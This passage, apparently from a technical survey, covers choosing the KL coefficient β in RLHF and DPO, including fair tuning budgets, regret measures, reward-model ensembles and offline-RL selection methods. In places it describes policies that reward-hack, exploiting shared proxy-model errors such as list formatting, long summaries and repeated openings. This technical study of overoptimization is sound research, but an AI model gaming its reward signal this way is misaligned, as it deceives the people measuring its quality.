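Developers who lack a gold score might choose β with a measure that requires no new ratings, such as the loss on held-out preference pairs. Mahadik and colleagues tested this for DPO with 1,300 held-out pairs. They took the setting with the lowest loss at each of five model sizes and calculated its normalized regret (0 for the best setting, 1 for the worst). The mean regret was 0.50 on seven static benchmarks (those with fixed scoring rules), 0.62 on four chat benchmarks scored by a judge model, and 0.53 on all eleven. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

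One possible reason is that β appears in the DPO loss, so losses at different values of β are not directly comparable. But ranking the learning rates separately at each β did not solve the problem, as the correlation with overall benchmark performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. Another signal available during training is how often the model ranks the preferred response above the rejected one. This would have looked reliable to a researcher who tested only small models, since its correlations were 0.95 and 1.00 at the two smallest sizes, but they were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 at the others.

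In an earlier experiment, Mahadik and colleagues used a search algorithm to minimize validation loss over 20 trials per model size. Mean regret was lower, at 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. But these searches covered a wider range of settings, and including very bad settings makes any given shortfall look smaller on a normalized scale. At 1.7 billion parameters, the trial with the lowest validation loss still ranked 16th of 18 on chat.

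Benchmarks are more informative than validation loss, but the best settings can differ from one benchmark to another. At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and ten times higher for static benchmarks. At 0.6 billion, the best β was 0.01 for chat and 0.04 for static benchmarks. Describing a baseline as "tuned" is therefore incomplete without naming the quality measure, because tuning on another measure can produce a different baseline.

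Changing the judge mattered less. Two judge models from different developers ranked the nine core settings similarly at the four larger sizes, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, but disagreed at the smallest (−0.27). Their agreement at the larger sizes makes it less likely that one judge's peculiarities produced the ranking, though both judges could still share a bias.

All of this evidence comes from DPO, which has no learned reward model to exploit. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found a related failure when they trained language models against different reward models and collected human votes on the results. Among the top reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, an established test of reward models, tended to produce worse language models. A developer can't assume that a quick test of the reward model will predict the outcome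 of training.

### Searching against a flawed judge

Choosing settings by a judge's score is itself a form of optimization, and it can exploit the judge's errors. Suppose the judge's score for each trained policy is the gold score plus an error, both normally distributed and independent, with variances σ_G² and σ_e². A search that keeps the policy with the highest judge score overstates its improvement over the average policy. On average, the real share of that improvement is

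σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_e²)

If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is error. Using more prompts will not reduce this error, because it comes from a consistent bias in scoring that policy, such as a preference for its long answers, rather than from measurement noise.

In this simple model, trying more settings never reduces the winner's expected gold score, but it makes the winner's judge score overstate its quality more. The gold score can fall when the judge's errors are largest among the policies it scores highest, and a search over β can easily produce that pattern. Suppose the proxy reward model and the judge both overrate long answers. Policies trained with a small β learn to write long answers because the proxy rewards them, and the judge overrates those policies too. Extending the grid to smaller β can then overoptimize the judge, raising the best judge score while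 lowering the winner's gold score.

Frick and colleagues observed this kind of decline when they drew up to 32 responses per prompt, used a reward model to pick one and checked whether it was correct. On a programming benchmark, many reward models' picks got worse as the number of responses grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also an incorrect one that the reward model scores too highly. Choosing from a grid of nine settings applies much less optimization pressure than training does, so the effect should usually be smaller, but a wide search with many checkpoints applies more pressure than the grid.

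### The same problem in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from logged data, such as records of a robot's past movements, without letting it act in the real environment. Researchers in that field faced this problem earlier. If trying out a policy during training is too risky or expensive, so is trying out every candidate to choose hyperparameters. Yet *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) observes that most papers in the field avoid the issue and report results for the best settings.

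Some hyperparameters are easy to tune without the environment. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that held-out data can test a model that predicts the logged actions or their results. Held-out data can't test a new policy in the same way, because logged data doesn't show what that policy would achieve. The paper therefore lets the user adjust one hyperparameter at run time, which controls how closely the policy follows the logged behaviour. Similarly, in RLHF, held-out comparisons can help to tune the reward model but can't directly show which β will produce the best policy.

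*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) tested how well policies can be ranked using only logged data. For each simulated control task, the researchers trained 256 policies with three algorithms. Two kept the policy close to the logged behaviour, while the third, D4PG, freely optimized a learned estimate of value. They ranked the policies by estimated value, then ran them in the environment to find their actual value. In extreme cases, a D4PG policy had the highest estimated value but the lowest actual value.

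Two changes made the rankings much better. One was to train a new value estimate for each finished policy on the same logged data, instead of reusing the estimate that the policy had optimized. The other was to use algorithms that stayed close to the data. With both changes, the rank correlation between estimated and actual value was above 0.9 on most tasks.

A rough equivalent in RLHF would be to rank finished policies with a new reward model. But a model trained on the same comparisons as the proxy could share many of the proxy's errors. The results also suggest that easily obtained signals work best for policies that have not moved far from the initial policy, and worst for heavily optimized ones, where overoptimization occurs.

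Paine and colleagues also measured regret@k, which assumes that a few policies can be evaluated directly. A signal that requires no such evaluation selects k candidates, and regret@k is the difference in actual value between the best policy overall and the best of those k. With five candidates, regret was often close to zero for the algorithms that stayed near the training data. A developer could likewise use an automatic signal to make a shortlist and reserve human ratings for the final choice.

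Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, argue that papers should report results for several evaluation budgets, where the budget is the number of policies that a developer may try in the real environment. For each budget they calculate the expected score of the best policy when the candidates are a random choice from those trained. Their results for a simulated hopping robot compare behavioural cloning, which simply imitates the logged actions, with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a more complex algorithm:

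| Policies evaluated | Behavioural cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 |
| 8 | only 3 settings | 2,391 |
| 30 | only 3 settings | 2,832 |

Imitation is the better choice for a developer who can evaluate only three policies, although a conventional paper would report 2,832 for CQL against 2,179 for imitation and conclude that CQL is much better. Similarly, if a mitigation and a tuned baseline have the same peak score but one needs fewer evaluations to reach it, that one could be the better choice for a developer who can run only a few.

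*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) makes the test stricter in two ways. It defines a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, so researchers can't choose a new range for every task. It also counts single noisy trials instead of assuming that one evaluation reveals a policy's true quality. In the paper's simulations, a bandit algorithm decides which of eight policies to try next, then recommends one. This is closer to human evaluation, where each rating provides only a little information about a policy.

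### Mitigations that need the gold score

The complaint about leakage also applies to mitigations, because many have settings that someone must choose. For example, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations using two proxy rewards. One measured similarity to a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question. Their gold score was an average of other measures of wording and diversity. They chose this score because optimizing either proxy too far would lower it, not because it modelled human preferences.

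Their method tries to stop each reward at its "proxy point", the value beyond which a higher reward means a lower gold score. To find these points, they trained policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score throughout training. They then fitted a surface to the gold score as a function of the two rewards and took the proxy points from its maximum, at 0.23 for similarity and 0.48 for intent. In the most successful version, a second stage of training keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point while holding both rewards at these values. The weights on the rewards adjust automatically during training.

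This version did better than PPO with fixed weights. It was also more stable when the researchers trained both for three times as long, so it depended less on the stopping point. But setting the thresholds 10% too high or too low reduced the gold score. Choosing the thresholds also requires the gold score, as did the choice they replaced.

For fairness, Moskovitz and colleagues chose the baseline's reward weights from ten runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. But the two methods may still have used the gold score unequally, because choosing among ten finished runs can take as few as ten gold evaluations, whereas the fitted surface uses evaluations from many points in each run. A later variant saves a great deal of compute by searching for the thresholds within a single run of twice the usual length, but it still needs a gold evaluation for each new pair of thresholds.

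The authors acknowledge that every approach they tested needs "at least some minimal degree of access to the true objective". Other researchers need the same access when they use the method for comparison. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* also trained policies without a KL penalty and plotted their scores against the gold model to find a threshold for the method. A mitigation avoids the need for this access only if its default settings work on new models and datasets.

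### Giving every method the same gold queries

Developers can usually get some human evaluation, so a comparison that allowed the tuned baseline none would be too strict. But telling similar settings apart can take many ratings. Suppose raters compare each policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent, and two policies have win rates near 50% that differ by five points. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,570 ratings per policy, or about 14,100 for nine policies. A developer who can collect only 1,000 ratings has some gold signal, but too little to rank nine similar settings reliably.

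A fair comparison therefore gives every method the same number of gold queries for tuning, where one query is one rating of a response or a pair of responses. The protocol below adapts the offline reinforcement learning work to RLHF:

1. Before looking at any gold scores, fix the range of every hyperparameter and the rule for choosing between settings. If pilot runs helped to set the ranges, count their gold queries too.
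2. Divide the prompts into a tuning set and a reporting set.
3. Give each method Q queries on the tuning set. It may use them on different values of β, on checkpoints, on thresholds or on repeated measurements of the leading candidates.
4. Commit to one setting and stopping rule per method, then retrain with new seeds.
5. Score the new runs on the reporting set, with the same number of queries for each method. These queries do not count towards Q.
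6. Repeat the comparison for several values of Q, including zero, where each method must use its published defaults.

With Q = 4,500, for example, the plain baseline could use 500 ratings for each of nine values of β. It could instead score three checkpoints from each of three runs. A constrained method might use 4,000 ratings on eight checkpoints from its pilot runs to find its thresholds, and the other 500 to check the result. With 500 ratings per candidate, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is about 3.2 points, so it would often be better to drop the weakest candidates early and use their remaining ratings on the leaders.

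The researcher does not need new training runs for every Q. As Jackson and colleagues do with trial scores, the researcher can store many gold ratings for each trained policy, then simulate the search repeatedly by sampling from them. Only the settings selected in these simulated searches need to be retrained with new seeds. If a gold model supplies the ratings, the limit on queries is artificial, but it makes the experiment resemble a project that has to pay people for ratings.

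If developers would have only a worse signal in deployment, such as a small judge model, limiting the number of queries to the gold model is not enough. The researcher should tune both methods with that signal and use the gold model only for the final report. The result then includes the damage from overoptimizing the judge, which tuning with the gold model would hide.

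## Measuring the loss when the KL coefficient is wrong

The sweep used to tune a baseline also provides the data for measuring its regret. After training each method at several values of β, a researcher can plot gold score against log β to see how quickly the score falls on either side of the best setting. The log scale makes halving β and doubling it errors of the same size.

### Measurements on the plot

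Let G(β) be the gold score of the policy trained with KL coefficient β, minus the starting policy's gold score, and let β* be the coefficient with the highest G. An error factor of f = 2 means the coefficient is half or twice β*.

| Measurement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Regret with too weak a penalty | G(β*) − G(β*/f) |
| Regret with too strong a penalty | G(β*) − G(f·β*) |
| Width | Largest β divided by smallest β in the range around β* where G stays within 5% of its peak |
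| Worst-case score | Lowest G(β) over a range of β fixed before the sweep |

Subtracting the starting policy's score matters for the width because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Without the subtraction, adding 100 to every raw score would bring almost every setting within 5% of the peak.

The loss from too weak a penalty should be reported separately from the loss from too strong a penalty, because the two can differ a lot. *SuperHF* (2023) lists the test reward of an RLHF baseline at ten KL coefficients. The best reward was −1.85, at β = 0.2. Halving β lowered the reward by 0.92, while doubling it lowered the reward by 0.28. The paper attributes the low rewards at small β to unstable training, so the loss from a weak penalty is not always due to overoptimization.

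In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained language models at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and averaged the gap between each final loss and the best one. They capped each loss at that of an untrained model, so a single failed run could not dominate the average. The equivalent for the KL coefficient β is mean regret over a fixed range of values, counting any score below the starting policy's as equal to it. This floor suits a developer who would notice a failed run and keep the old model. If the developer might deploy the result anyway, the worst-case score without a floor is more relevant.

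The other measurement simulates a coarse search. Attia and Koren (2025), in *Learning Rate Annealing Improves Tuning Robustness in Stochastic Optimization*, trained image classifiers on a fine grid of learning rates, split it into coarser grids and averaged the best result from each. When neighbouring rates were a factor of about 22 apart, error rose by 0.61 percentage points with a fixed learning rate but by only 0.30 with cosine decay. On fine grids the differences were minimal. To count as more robust, a mitigation that ties with the tuned baseline would need to lose less performance than the baseline on coarse grids of β.

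### An illustrative calculation

The percentages below come from an assumed curve, not from experiments. They show how large these quantities could be and why the two sides differ.

Take the curve of Gao and colleagues, R(d) = d(a − b ln d), which peaks at d* with height b·d*. If d = x·d*, then, because a − b ln d* = b,

R(d) = x·d*(b − b ln x), and so R(d)/R(d*) = x(1 − ln x)

Both constants cancel, so the fraction of the peak gain that remains depends only on the policy's relative distance from d*.

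The next step is to relate d to β. Suppose that the proxy's scores for the starting policy's responses are Gaussian with standard deviation s, and that training reaches the exact solution of its objective. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that as λ = 1/β rises, the KL distance grows at a rate of λ times the variance of the reward under the current policy. Reweighting a Gaussian by exp(λr) moves its mean but leaves its variance at s², which gives

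KL = s²/(2β²), and so d = s/(√2·β)

Halving β therefore doubles d. Now imagine a second method with the same gold-score curve, but whose d is proportional to 1/√β:

| β relative to the best | Peak gain kept if d ∝ 1/β | Peak gain kept if d ∝ 1/√β |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | −155% | 61% |
| Half | 61% | 92% |
| Double | 85% | 95% |
| Four times | 60% | 85% |

The negative entry means the policy ends up well below its starting point. The first method stays within 5% of its peak over a 1.9-fold range of β, and the second over a 3.6-fold range. For small errors, the fraction lost is about (ln x)²/2, so a method whose d responds half as strongly to β loses about a quarter as much for the same error in β.

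A coarse grid can make this robustness look like a higher peak. With threefold steps, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, the best β may fall between two grid values. In the worst case, the first method's best run achieves about 85% of its peak gain and the second method's achieves about 96%. The second method then appears to have a higher peak, although the true peaks are identical.

If the Gaussian assumption fails, d can grow faster or more slowly than 1/β. It grows faster if the proxy gives a few responses enormous scores, because the variance rises as the policy shifts toward them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors of this kind. Growth is slower if the reward has a ceiling and the policy is already near it, because the variance shrinks. The calculation assumes nothing about the proxy's errors beyond the gold-score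 curve. Gaussian errors independent of true quality could not produce that curve, because the gold score would then never fall, as Gao and colleagues show.

### Measured losses with reward model ensembles

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, provide enough data to calculate regret for a single reward model and for several kinds of ensemble. At each of three sizes, base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion), they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, differing only in random seed. They then finetuned each model five times on human preference data to make 25 reward models per size.

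A finetune ensemble combines five reward models finetuned from the same pretrained model. A pretrain ensemble combines five finetuned from different pretrained models, so their errors should have less in common. The combined reward is the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes responses the five models disagree on. The gold model was a larger T5 (XXL) finetuned on the same preference data.

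The table gives gold scores for helpfulness, a dialogue task, with base-size reward models. It omits two of the β values tested so that adjacent values differ by a factor of two. SD stands for standard deviation, and the last two columns are regrets calculated from the scores.

| Reward | β = 0.025 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | Regret at half the best β | Regret at twice the best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
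| Single model | −0.349 | 1.028 | 1.432 | 0.937 | 0.404 | 0.495 |
| Finetune, mean | 0.041 | 1.503 | 1.497 | 0.980 | 1.462 | 0.006 |
| Finetune, mean minus SD | 0.240 | 1.585 | 1.432 | 0.949 | 1.345 | 0.153 |
| Finetune, median | 0.153 | 1.445 | 1.489 | 0.976 | 0.044 | 0.513 |
| Pretrain, mean | 1.220 | 1.750 | 1.506 | 0.958 | 0.530 | 0.244 |
| Pretrain, mean minus SD | 0.636 | 1.696 | 1.342 | 0.932 | 1.060 | 0.354 |
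| Pretrain, median | 1.166 | 1.662 | 1.537 | 1.014 | 0.496 | 0.125 |

The finetune ensemble with the mean has a peak score only 0.07 above the single model's, and the two score nearly the same at β = 0.1 and above. At β = 0.05, however, the ensemble leads by 0.475. At β = 0.025 the ensemble's score collapses too, so it extends the usable range of β downwards by about a factor of two.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the ensemble's mean reward does not prevent this drop. When β falls from 0.05 to 0.025, the finetune ensemble's score falls from 1.503 to 0.041 with the mean and from 1.585 to 0.240 with the mean minus standard deviation. At β = 0.025, the pretrain ensemble scores lower with the subtraction (0.636) than with the plain mean (1.220). Both scores are still higher than the finetune ensemble's, so diversity among the reward models matters more here than how conservatively their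 rewards are combined.

The regret columns are much less reliable than the scores. By regret at half the best β, the finetune ensemble looks more fragile than the single model (1.462 against 0.404), although it scores higher at every β in the table. This is because its regret is measured at β = 0.025 and the single model's at 0.05. The finetune mean and median scores never differ by more than 0.112 at the same β, yet their regrets are 1.462 and 0.044. Which β counts as the mean's best depends on a difference of 0.006 between two scores. The tables give no error bars, and a difference that small could easily be noise.

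A parabola in log β fitted through the scores at 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 peaks near β = 0.07 for both the mean and the median, with regrets of about 0.73 and 0.62 respectively for an error factor of two. Because a parabola is symmetric, it gives the same regret whether the penalty is too weak or too strong, but the fit does show that the huge difference in the table comes from the grid. The worst-case score avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on locating β*. Between β = 0.025 and 0.2, it is −0.349 for the single model, 0.041 for the finetune mean and 0.958 for the pretrain mean.

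With the mean, the pretrain ensemble's peak is also 0.318 higher than the single model's. At β = 0.025, its advantage is 1.569, about five times as large. Comparing the methods only at that coefficient would mostly measure the damage from a poor setting.

A larger reward model can improve robustness as much as an ensemble. One large reward model scored 1.511, 1.834 and 1.478 at β = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. It beat the best base-size ensemble at the two smaller coefficients and nearly equalled it at the third, with 770 million parameters compared with the ensemble's 1.1 billion across five models. Comparisons of robustness should therefore include a single reward model with as many parameters as the whole ensemble.

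At XL size, the single model's best β was 0.025, with a score of 2.321. The ensembles did best at 0.01, the lowest value tried, where the pretrain mean scored 2.651. Their scores may peak at a still smaller β, so these results don't show how much they lose when the penalty is too weak. The pretrain mean's peak score is at least 0.33 higher than the best score among the tested single-model settings.

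The closest case to a tie is the summarization task with base-size reward models:

| Reward | β = 0.01 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −1.784 | −0.458 | −0.397 | −0.783 |
| Finetune, mean | −1.310 | −0.456 | −0.389 | −0.785 |
| Finetune, median | −1.939 | −0.509 | −0.376 | −0.789 |

At β = 0.3 the three scores are nearly equal, and the peaks at β = 0.1 differ by at most 0.021. With a coefficient ten times too small, the mean ensemble lost less than the single model, while the median ensemble lost more. Whether ensembling made training more robust here therefore depended on how the researchers combined the models' scores.

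### Coefficients in different units

A range of β means little unless both methods' rewards are on the same scale. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used coefficients of 5, 50 and 500, far above the usual values, because its reward was so large, so these coefficients don't show that the method tolerates much stronger penalties than others do.

Averaging reward models shrinks the scale of the reward. Suppose each model's score is the sum of a shared signal and an independent error, each with variance 1. A single model's score has variance 2, while the mean of five has variance 1 + 1/5 = 1.2. The mean's standard deviation is about 77% of the single model's, so the same β acts like a penalty 1.29 times as strong. That alone would lower the ensemble's best β by about a quarter, which would explain part of the shift in the helpfulness data, though probably not a full factor of two.

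Rescaling each method's reward before the sweep, as Ziegler and colleagues did, puts the coefficients in the same units. Changing only the scale moves the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis, so the width and the regret at a stated error factor stay the same. The worst-case score over a fixed range does change, and it favours whichever method has its best β near the middle of the range. Wortsman and colleagues recommend moving the range with the best setting. But for someone who plans to reuse a published β without any search, the shift is itself a drawback, and the range should stay where it is.

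Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the mean of their rewards and often divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this division changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. In the original reward units, the coefficient becomes β times the group's standard deviation, so the same β gives a different penalty strength on each prompt.

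Values of β aren't comparable between starting models, even when the rewards are identical. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that getting 90% of a model's outputs to pass an automatic check requires a β of 0.23 if the starting model passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes 50% of the time. Sweeping the same β values on two starting models therefore tests different ranges of behaviour.

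A change of scale that isn't proportional is harder to detect. Wortsman and colleagues give the example of taking the square root of the learning rate before passing it to the optimizer, which makes comparisons of sensitivity meaningless. Similarly, if a developer redefines the baseline's coefficient so that d is proportional to 1/√β, the regret from halving the coefficient falls from 39% to 8% in the calculation above, although the baseline can reach exactly the same policies. The developer benefits only if their uncertainty about the right value does not grow by the same amount in the new units.

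### Wide ranges and short runs

A method can also have a wide range because β hardly affects it. Wortsman and colleagues note that a network that performs at chance at every learning rate would have a sensitivity of zero, so they advise reading the measure together with the full curve. For β, the KL distances at the two ends of the sweep are also worth reporting. If they are nearly the same, another setting, such as the learning rate or the number of steps, is limiting the policy and needs its own sweep.

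Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models with online DPO, in which a judge model ranks new pairs of responses throughout training. They lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002, a factor of 50. The KL distance at the peak gold score rose from 0.061 to 0.887, so d grew by a factor of only 3.8. These distances are approximate because they come from smoothed data, but the growth is far below the factor of 50 expected from the exact solution, where d scales as 1/β. The peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo and was highest at the lowest β tried, so this sweep can't show how much a still weaker penalty would lower the rating.

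Short training is one possible reason for such a weak response. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL distance grows roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run with β = 0 that stops at d* would look perfectly tuned, but twice as many steps would take it to 2d*, where the formula gives 61% of the peak gain. Lambert notes that a policy with a higher penalty may need more steps to reach the same point. A short sweep can thus understate the regret from a weak penalty and overstate the regret from a strong one.

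Eisenstein and colleagues trained every policy for 20,000 steps and scored the last checkpoint. They argue that only runs near convergence give a fair comparison, because a policy partway through a run may have a lower reward than training could achieve at that KL distance. If the gold score depends only on KL distance, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the low scores Eisenstein and colleagues report at small β overstate the loss for a developer who can return to an earlier checkpoint.

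If the penalty is too weak, a developer who has gold scores for the saved checkpoints can recover most of the loss by choosing the best one, without another run. If the penalty is too strong, no checkpoint has reached d*, and the developer has to train again. Reporting regret for both the last checkpoint and the best one distinguishes these cases. Repeating a few settings at twice the training length shows whether the regret curve still changes with longer training.

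In DPO, changing β affects the optimization as well as the KL penalty, because the loss depends on the policy's log-ratios only through their product with β. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) therefore compares runs in which the learning rate times β stays constant. Such runs can reach the same loss at different KL distances, although on one noisy dataset their validation losses still differed by up to 0.03 nats. A sweep over β at one learning rate mixes the two effects, so part of the measured regret may disappear when the learning rate is tuned at each β.

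### Gold models that share the proxy's errors

The choice of gold model affects the measured regret most when the KL penalty is too weak, because that is when policies exploit the proxy reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues worried that their gold model, T5-XXL, might share errors with proxies trained on the same preference data, so they added a second judge, PaLM-2-Large, which had not seen that data. For each prompt, it compared the trained policy's response with the starting policy's eight times in each order, and the majority decided the winner. The researchers had the resources to do this only for the XL reward models.

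Ensembles scored better under both judges, but PaLM-2 revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as KL distance grew. Under T5-XXL, the XL ensembles got their best helpfulness scores at the smallest β. A researcher who used only T5-XXL could therefore underestimate β* and conclude that a weak penalty is safe.

Every member of an ensemble shared some errors. On the helpfulness task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and three of its members, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Training for factual consistency instead made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers. Averaging can't correct an error that all five models make, and a gold model that shares the error will score the result as an improvement.

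*Unpacking DPO and PPO* contains a similar warning. With one of its reward models, overall performance fell as β shrank, but the score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, was highest at the lowest β shown. The paper attributes this to the reward models having learned from GPT-4's preferences, so that optimizing them harder also raised GPT-4's scores. Measured by AlpacaEval alone, setting β too low would cause no regret.

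A gold model from a different family, trained on different data, reduces this risk. It also helps to plot simple statistics against β, such as response length, the share of answers with lists and the share with the same first sentence. Raychev and colleagues found that in one run, 94% of the outputs from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating opened with the same line. The gold judge was from the same model family as the policy and the proxy, and had labeled the proxy's training data.

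### Plotting against KL distance as well

A plot of gold score against β shows what a developer loses by choosing badly. A second plot, of the same runs against d, helps to explain why. The combinations below assume that both methods have been trained to convergence:

| Mitigation's curve against β | Mitigation's curve against d | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same width, shifted sideways | Same as the baseline's | The reward has a different scale |
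| Wider | Same as the baseline's | β moves the policy less, and redefining the baseline's β could do the same |
| Wider | Higher than the baseline's at large d | The reward is harder to exploit |
| Wider, with little change in d | Points bunched together | Another setting limits the policy |

The pretrain ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues fit the third row, since they achieved higher gold scores at a given KL distance, which rescaling β could not have done. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also plots its baseline's sweep against KL distance, next to the path of its own method, and argues that the penalty controls how far the policy moves while the method controls the direction.

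The second plot can't replace the first, because a peak at a larger d doesn't mean that a method is more robust. Two methods may use KL distance differently, as best-of-n and reinforcement learning do. The height and shape of the curves are more informative than their horizontal position. The plot should also be labeled with its estimator of KL distance. The plain average of log-ratios is noisy and can be negative, while the alternative in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, half the mean squared log-ratio, is accurate only for small distances.

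Both plots need repeated runs. When *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL coefficient and plotted final reward against KL distance, the points did not form a smooth curve, which the paper attributes to noise in training. With one run per coefficient, a lucky result can move β* to a neighbouring value and change every regret calculated from it. Extra seeds are most useful at β*, at its neighbours, and at the coefficients the researcher chose in advance for reporting regret.

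## Measuring how much tuning a method needs

Regret at a wrong coefficient matters most to a developer who does no tuning. Most developers do some, so they also need to know how much tuning on their own task gains over a setting that works fairly well across tasks, and how many runs it takes. Research on reinforcement learning with simulated robots, text classification and optimizers provides measures of both.

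### Hyperparameter sensitivity

Adkins and colleagues measure how much a method gains from separate tuning on each task. They first put the tasks on a common scale, because good scores on one simulated robot can be orders of magnitude higher than on another. For each task they pool the results of all algorithms and settings and find the 5th and 95th percentiles, p₅ and p₉₅. The normalized score of a setting is

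Γ = (score − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅)

A score near 0 is therefore among the worst results on that task and a score near 1 is among the best. Hyperparameter sensitivity is

Φ = mean over tasks of [max over h of Γ(task, h)] − max over h of [mean over tasks of Γ(task, h)]

where h is a complete hyperparameter setting. The first term is the tuned score, with the best setting for each task. The second is the score of the best single setting used on every task. Φ is never negative, because someone who tunes for each task can always pick the same setting every time.

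Suppose that a baseline and a mitigation have these normalized gold scores, invented for illustration:

| Method and task | β = 0.01 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, task A | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Baseline, task B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Baseline, mean | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Mitigation, task A | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mitigation, task B | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Mitigation, mean | 0.875 | 0.975 | 0.9 |

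Both methods reach 1.0 on both tasks, so a table of peak scores would show a tie. The best single coefficient for both is 0.03, which gives a mean score of 0.75 for the baseline and 0.975 for the mitigation. Subtracting these means from 1.0 gives sensitivities of 0.25 and 0.025.

These figures understate how much performance a developer could lose on a new task, because the best single setting is chosen using results from every task, including the new one. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) also measure transfer by choosing the best setting on all the other tasks and scoring it on the one left out. In the example, the baseline's best β on task B scores 0.4 on task A, and its best β on task A scores 0.2 on task B. Its mean after transfer is 0.3, compared with 0.875 for the mitigation. The test is unusually harsh with only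 two tasks, because each setting is chosen from results on a single task.

Kleuker and colleagues compared variants of soft actor-critic (SAC), a control algorithm, in about 27,000 runs on fourteen tasks. On the tasks with continuous actions, their best variant kept about 75% of its peak performance after transfer, while PPO kept less than half.

### The performance-sensitivity plane

Adkins and colleagues plot sensitivity on the horizontal axis and the tuned score on the vertical axis. A reference algorithm sits at the centre, with a diagonal of slope 1 through it. They distinguish five regions:

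| Region | Tuned score, compared with the reference | Sensitivity, compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher | Lower |
| 2 | Higher | Higher, but by less than the gain in score |
| 3 | Lower | Lower, by more than the loss in score |
| 4 | Higher | Higher, by more than the gain in score |
| 5 | Lower | Higher |

The tuned score minus the sensitivity is the score of the best single setting, so every point on the diagonal has the same single-setting score as the reference. Methods in regions 1, 2 and 3 beat the reference when all tasks must share one setting, while methods in region 4 beat it only when tuned separately for each task. In the example, the mitigation has the same tuned score as the baseline and a lower sensitivity, so it lies directly to the left of the baseline, on the border between regions 1 and 3.

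Absolute sensitivity can make methods with low peak scores look more robust than they are, so Kleuker and colleagues divide it by the peak score to get relative sensitivity. On the continuous tasks, their best variant had about the same absolute sensitivity as SAC but a higher peak, so its relative sensitivity was lower, at 0.138 compared with 0.175 for SAC and 0.379 for PPO. When two methods have the same peak, the division does not affect the comparison.

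### How many hyperparameters need tuning

Two methods can have the same sensitivity although one needs a search over a single hyperparameter and the other over a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore add a measure called effective hyperparameter dimensionality:

d = n − m

Here n is the number of hyperparameters, and m is the largest number of them that can keep their values from the best single setting on every task while tuning the others still achieves at least 95% of the tuned score. In the example, n = 1. With a shared β, the baseline reaches only 0.75, so d = 1, while the mitigation reaches 0.975, so d = 0.

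This measure is fairer to complex methods than a count of their hyperparameters. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists 12 or more interacting choices for RLHF with PPO, but some of them may work at the same value on every task. A mitigation that adds an ensemble size and an uncertainty weight does not necessarily have a higher d if fixed defaults for both work on every task.

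Finding out which hyperparameters matter takes experiments on several tasks. Omi and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm they ran on Atari games. In continuous control, the ACT algorithm depended most on the learning rate overall, but on five tasks it depended most on how many actions it planned at once.

### The PPO experiment

Adkins and colleagues applied both measures to PPO and six variants of it. Each variant normalizes one quantity in training, such as the network's inputs, the targets for its value estimates or the advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average). Supporters expect normalization to make tuning easier because reward scales differ between tasks, and normalizing should let the same step sizes and exploration-bonus weight work on all of them. The case for rescaling a reward model before choosing β is similar.

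The researchers tried five values for each of four hyperparameters, which makes 625 settings. They ran every setting 200 times on each of five simulated robots. With seven algorithms, that comes to 4.375 million runs.

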